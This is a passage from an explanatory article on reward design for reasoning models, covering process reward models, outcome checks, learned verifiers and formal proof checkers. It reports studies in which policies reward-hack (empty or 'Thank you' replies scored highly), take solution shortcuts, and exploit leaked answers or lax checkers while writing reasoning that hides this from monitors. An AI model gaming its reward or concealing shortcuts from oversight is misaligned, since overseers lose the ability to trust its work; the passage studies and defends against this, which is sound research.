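F is 1 if the answer has the right format, O is 1 if the program passes every test, and T is a reward model's score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1. A program that fails any test gets a reward of at most 1, however good its reasoning looks, while a correctly formatted one that passes them all gets between 2 and 3. The policy therefore can't increase its reward by replacing a working program with a persuasive explanation.

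The reasoning score also provides a training signal when all eight answers in a group pass the tests and would otherwise earn equal rewards. In such a group, though, what the policy learns depends only on the verifier. The tests keep the code working but can't prevent the reasoning from drifting towards whatever the verifier scores highly.

Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way. Averaged over several benchmarks, it solved 57.4% of problems, compared with 54.9% for the same model trained on tests alone and 50.4% before training. The 2.5-point improvement over training on tests alone is promising but uncertain. One of the largest gains, from 58.5% to 68.3% on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, seems to come from only four problems.

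In a later version of the work, *ReCode*, the team tried adding the reasoning score to every answer, whether or not the program passed. The reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps, while the quality of the code stopped improving. Weighting the reasoning score by the share of tests passed also worked less well than the strict rule.

The verifier in *ReCode* was not very good. Given sound and flawed reasoning about the same problem, it picked the sound reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a weak verifier can apparently be useful if outcomes are used to limit where its score applies.

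### Crediting the weakest step

PURE, a method from Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, changes how a PRM's step scores turn into credit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. PURE instead gives each step, up to and including the weakest one, the weakest step's score. Steps after that get nothing:

credit for step t = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, otherwise 0

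Here rₜ is the PRM's score for step t, n is the number of steps, and w is the weakest step. (In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation.) With invented scores for a four-step solution that goes wrong at the third step, the two rules give:

| Step | PRM score | Credit by sum | Credit by weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2. Describes a plan | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
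| 3. Makes an error | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4. Continues correctly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Adding up the step scores gives positive credit to the opening steps of a failed solution, so the policy learns to write more of them. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to think about problems without solving them. Training collapsed after 25 training steps, but it stayed stable for over 200 when each solution was scored by its weakest step.

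Their main experiment used about 8,000 mathematics problems and three kinds of reward: a PRM alone, checked answers alone, and the PRM on every problem plus checked answers on a random tenth. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Checked answers only | PRM and 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
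| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

(*Stop Summation* gives 49.3 for the second model with the PRM only, but its five results average 48.3.)

The mixture did best with all three models while using a tenth of the answers. Its five-point lead with the second model comes almost entirely from one set, AMC23, where its accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60%. On the other four sets, it led by less than a point on average. The benefit is probably closer to the two to three points seen with the other two models.

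The results in the "PRM only" column also depend partly on checked answers, because Cheng and colleagues reported the best version saved during each run, and choosing it requires knowing which answers were right. Every run with only a PRM ended in reward hacking. In the main run, the reward kept rising after step 270 while accuracy fell sharply. Policies learned to reply with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or with nothing, and the PRM gave these replies high scores.

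Checking a tenth of the answers prevented this in the main experiment. A policy that writes "Thank you" on unchecked problems will probably also write it on checked ones, where it earns nothing, so checking a small sample of outcomes can discourage a trick that the policy uses on every problem. It would do less against a trick that the policy uses only on problems without an answer key.

Training on the mixture still collapsed when the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. The collapse came at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct. Treating such solutions as wrong hardly helped, because the policy produced kinds of repetition that the researchers' detector missed.

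*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) combines the two signals more cautiously. Its process score reduces the credit for flawed parts of a trace and never adds any, so the policy can't raise its total by writing extra steps that the verifier rates highly.

### Judges with a reference answer

For an essay or a piece of advice, no program can check the outcome, but a developer can show the judge a good answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 open models as judges, each choosing the better of two responses. On average, the judges agreed with human annotators 73.7% of the time without a reference, and 79.1% of the time with a reference written by GPT-4o and detailed instructions on how to use it. With an older prompt that simply included the reference, agreement was only 74.0%.

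Weak judges gained the most from seeing the reference. Agreement rose from 60.1% with a basic prompt to 77.5% with the reference for Llama-3-8B, but only from 85.2% to 85.9% for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. This suggests that the reference mainly supplies knowledge the judge lacks.

Shi and colleagues had two small models act as their own judges during training. Each model first learned to imitate references written by DeepSeek-V3. It then wrote five answers per instruction, compared them in pairs, and trained to prefer its best answer over its worst. Letting the models see the reference while judging improved their final scores on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks by 2.3 to 5.6 points over judging without it.

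These gains are consistent, but LLM judges also produced the benchmark scores, and the earlier experiment with a policy that fooled Arena-Hard shows how misleading such scores can be. A reference is also only one acceptable answer, usually written by another model, so a judge that marks down departures from it may penalise a better answer. For a forecast, only the event itself could serve as a conclusive reference.

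Model verifiers make mistakes even when they compare a final answer with a known correct one. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,000 difficult science and mathematics questions and gave model verifiers the reference answer to each. The best specialised verifier was right 89% of the time overall when it saw only the final answer. Specialised verifiers tended to reject correct answers in an unfamiliar form, while general models accepted more wrong ones. An outcome reward based on such a verifier also has systematic errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

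### Right answers by the wrong method

Outcome checks also give full credit to a lucky guess. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often leading models reach correct answers by guessing, searching or recalling an answer instead of doing the reasoning the problem is meant to test, which they call solution hacking. For example, a model might spot a pattern in three cases and assert that it holds for all cases.

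Three AI judges voted on whether each solution took a shortcut, and no model judged its own work. They flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% to olympiad-level problems, and 37.4% to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers to the two harder sets, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

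Ren and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, because their judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts identified. But the judges also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound. With those two error rates, the judges would overestimate the frequency of shortcuts whenever the true figure was below about 30%. The judges flagged almost nothing on easy problems, so their false-alarm rate must be much lower there, but the figures for the strongest models could be too high or too low.

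Some of the methods labelled wrong are valid. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated that they were near 200,162, tested the numbers around there, and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is correct, and a user who wanted the primes would have no reason to object.

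The researchers also tried telling models not to take shortcuts and letting them decline to answer. Across three leading models, the strictest instructions cut the share of flagged solutions from 22.3% to 6.9%. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of solutions that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from flagged solutions, but the models also produced fewer sound ones.

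The researchers tested finished models, so their study can't show that outcome rewards caused the shortcuts. Flagged solutions became less common with each newer version of GPT and Gemini they tested.

### Reasoning that hides a shortcut

A policy that earns its reward through a shortcut may write reasoning that hides the shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. In one set of mathematics problems, the prompt included the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. They then trained small models, rewarding them for passing the check.

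The models learned to use these loopholes without mentioning them. In a problem about counting the ways to arrange seven books, one model's last line of working was 2! × 2! × 3! × 4, which is 96, but it gave the result as 48, the correct answer. Other models reasoned normally and put a minus sign in front of the final number.

Monitors that read the reasoning often missed the use of leaked answers. For models that had trained with leaked answers, the monitors reached an F1 score of about 0.7 in mathematics but below 0.1 in programming, where the reasoning gave a plausible justification for the leaked solution. The monitors were open Qwen models from 2024, so current ones would probably do better, especially on an error as obvious as the one about the books.

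The researchers' alternative, TRACE, measures how early a model could have earned its reward. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces an immediate answer at each, and checks whether that answer passes. A model that copies a leaked answer can pass almost from the start, while one that solves a hard problem usually needs most of its reasoning. TRACE flags an answer if it could have passed much earlier than the untrained model's answers typically do. On the same tests, it reached F1 scores of nearly 1.0 in mathematics and about 0.6 in programming.

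The method would be harder to use on forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues found that a forecasting model's immediate answer usually matches its final one even without a leak, so an early answer is only weak evidence of a leak. But leaks can easily occur in forecasting, because any article with the wrong date can reveal the outcome. Afifi and colleagues therefore passed every search result through three filters before their model could read it.

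### DeepSeek's return to a learned verifier

DeepSeek's choice of reward depends on the task. It trained its January 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Cheng and colleagues note that R1's developers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Fan and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in this kind of training.

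By November, another DeepSeek team was training a model on a learned verifier's scores. *DeepSeekMath-V2* gives two reasons why rewarding final answers had reached its limit. A right answer doesn't guarantee right reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check. Models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and also accepted other models' invalid proofs.

In a proof, the reasoning is the outcome, so a verifier lacks no information. It can still make mistakes, and the DeepSeek team had to train it carefully. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatally flawed, and the verifier earned more the closer its own score came to theirs:

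reward for the score = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward alone wouldn't stop the verifier from inventing flaws, so the team added meta-verification. Mathematicians graded the verifier's written analyses as well, and the team trained a second verifier to predict those grades. The first verifier's reward was then the product of the two:

reward = reward for the score × second verifier's grade for the analysis

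The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores did not become less accurate. The second verifier gave these grades and also supplied the reward, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the analyses improved.

The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. If the format is correct, its reward is

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-assessment)

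A writer that submits a fatally flawed proof and explains the flaw accurately can earn 0.24, but one that calls the same proof complete earns nothing. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The writer therefore does best by finding and correcting its own errors before it submits.

As the writer improved, the team kept retraining the verifier on the writer's new proofs. Most of the runs that ended in reward hacking lacked this step. In the last two rounds, no human labelled these proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, the second verification step confirmed or rejected the reported flaws, and a proof with no confirmed flaw counted as complete. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with expert opinion. However, if every analysis missed a proof's flaws, that proof would enter the training data as an example of correct reasoning.

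Human experts then graded the final proofs, an independent check that many experiments with LLM judges lack. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. The proofs that solved a problem completely had also passed all 64 of the system's own checks. The learned verifier's scores remained reliable under heavy optimisation on these problems, but the evidence covers only a few dozen competition problems.

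### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof checkers such as Lean remove the need for a learned verifier. The author, human or AI, writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Fluent wording doesn't affect the result, and a gap that a reader might overlook makes the check fail. A developer can use the result as a reward of 1 or 0.

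An invalid proof can almost never raise such a reward, but a policy can still exploit a badly written theorem. Lean's standard library, for instance, defines any number divided by zero as zero. If a developer asks for a proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, Lean will accept x = 0, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. The proof is valid for the statement as written, so someone still has to check that the statement means what its author intended.
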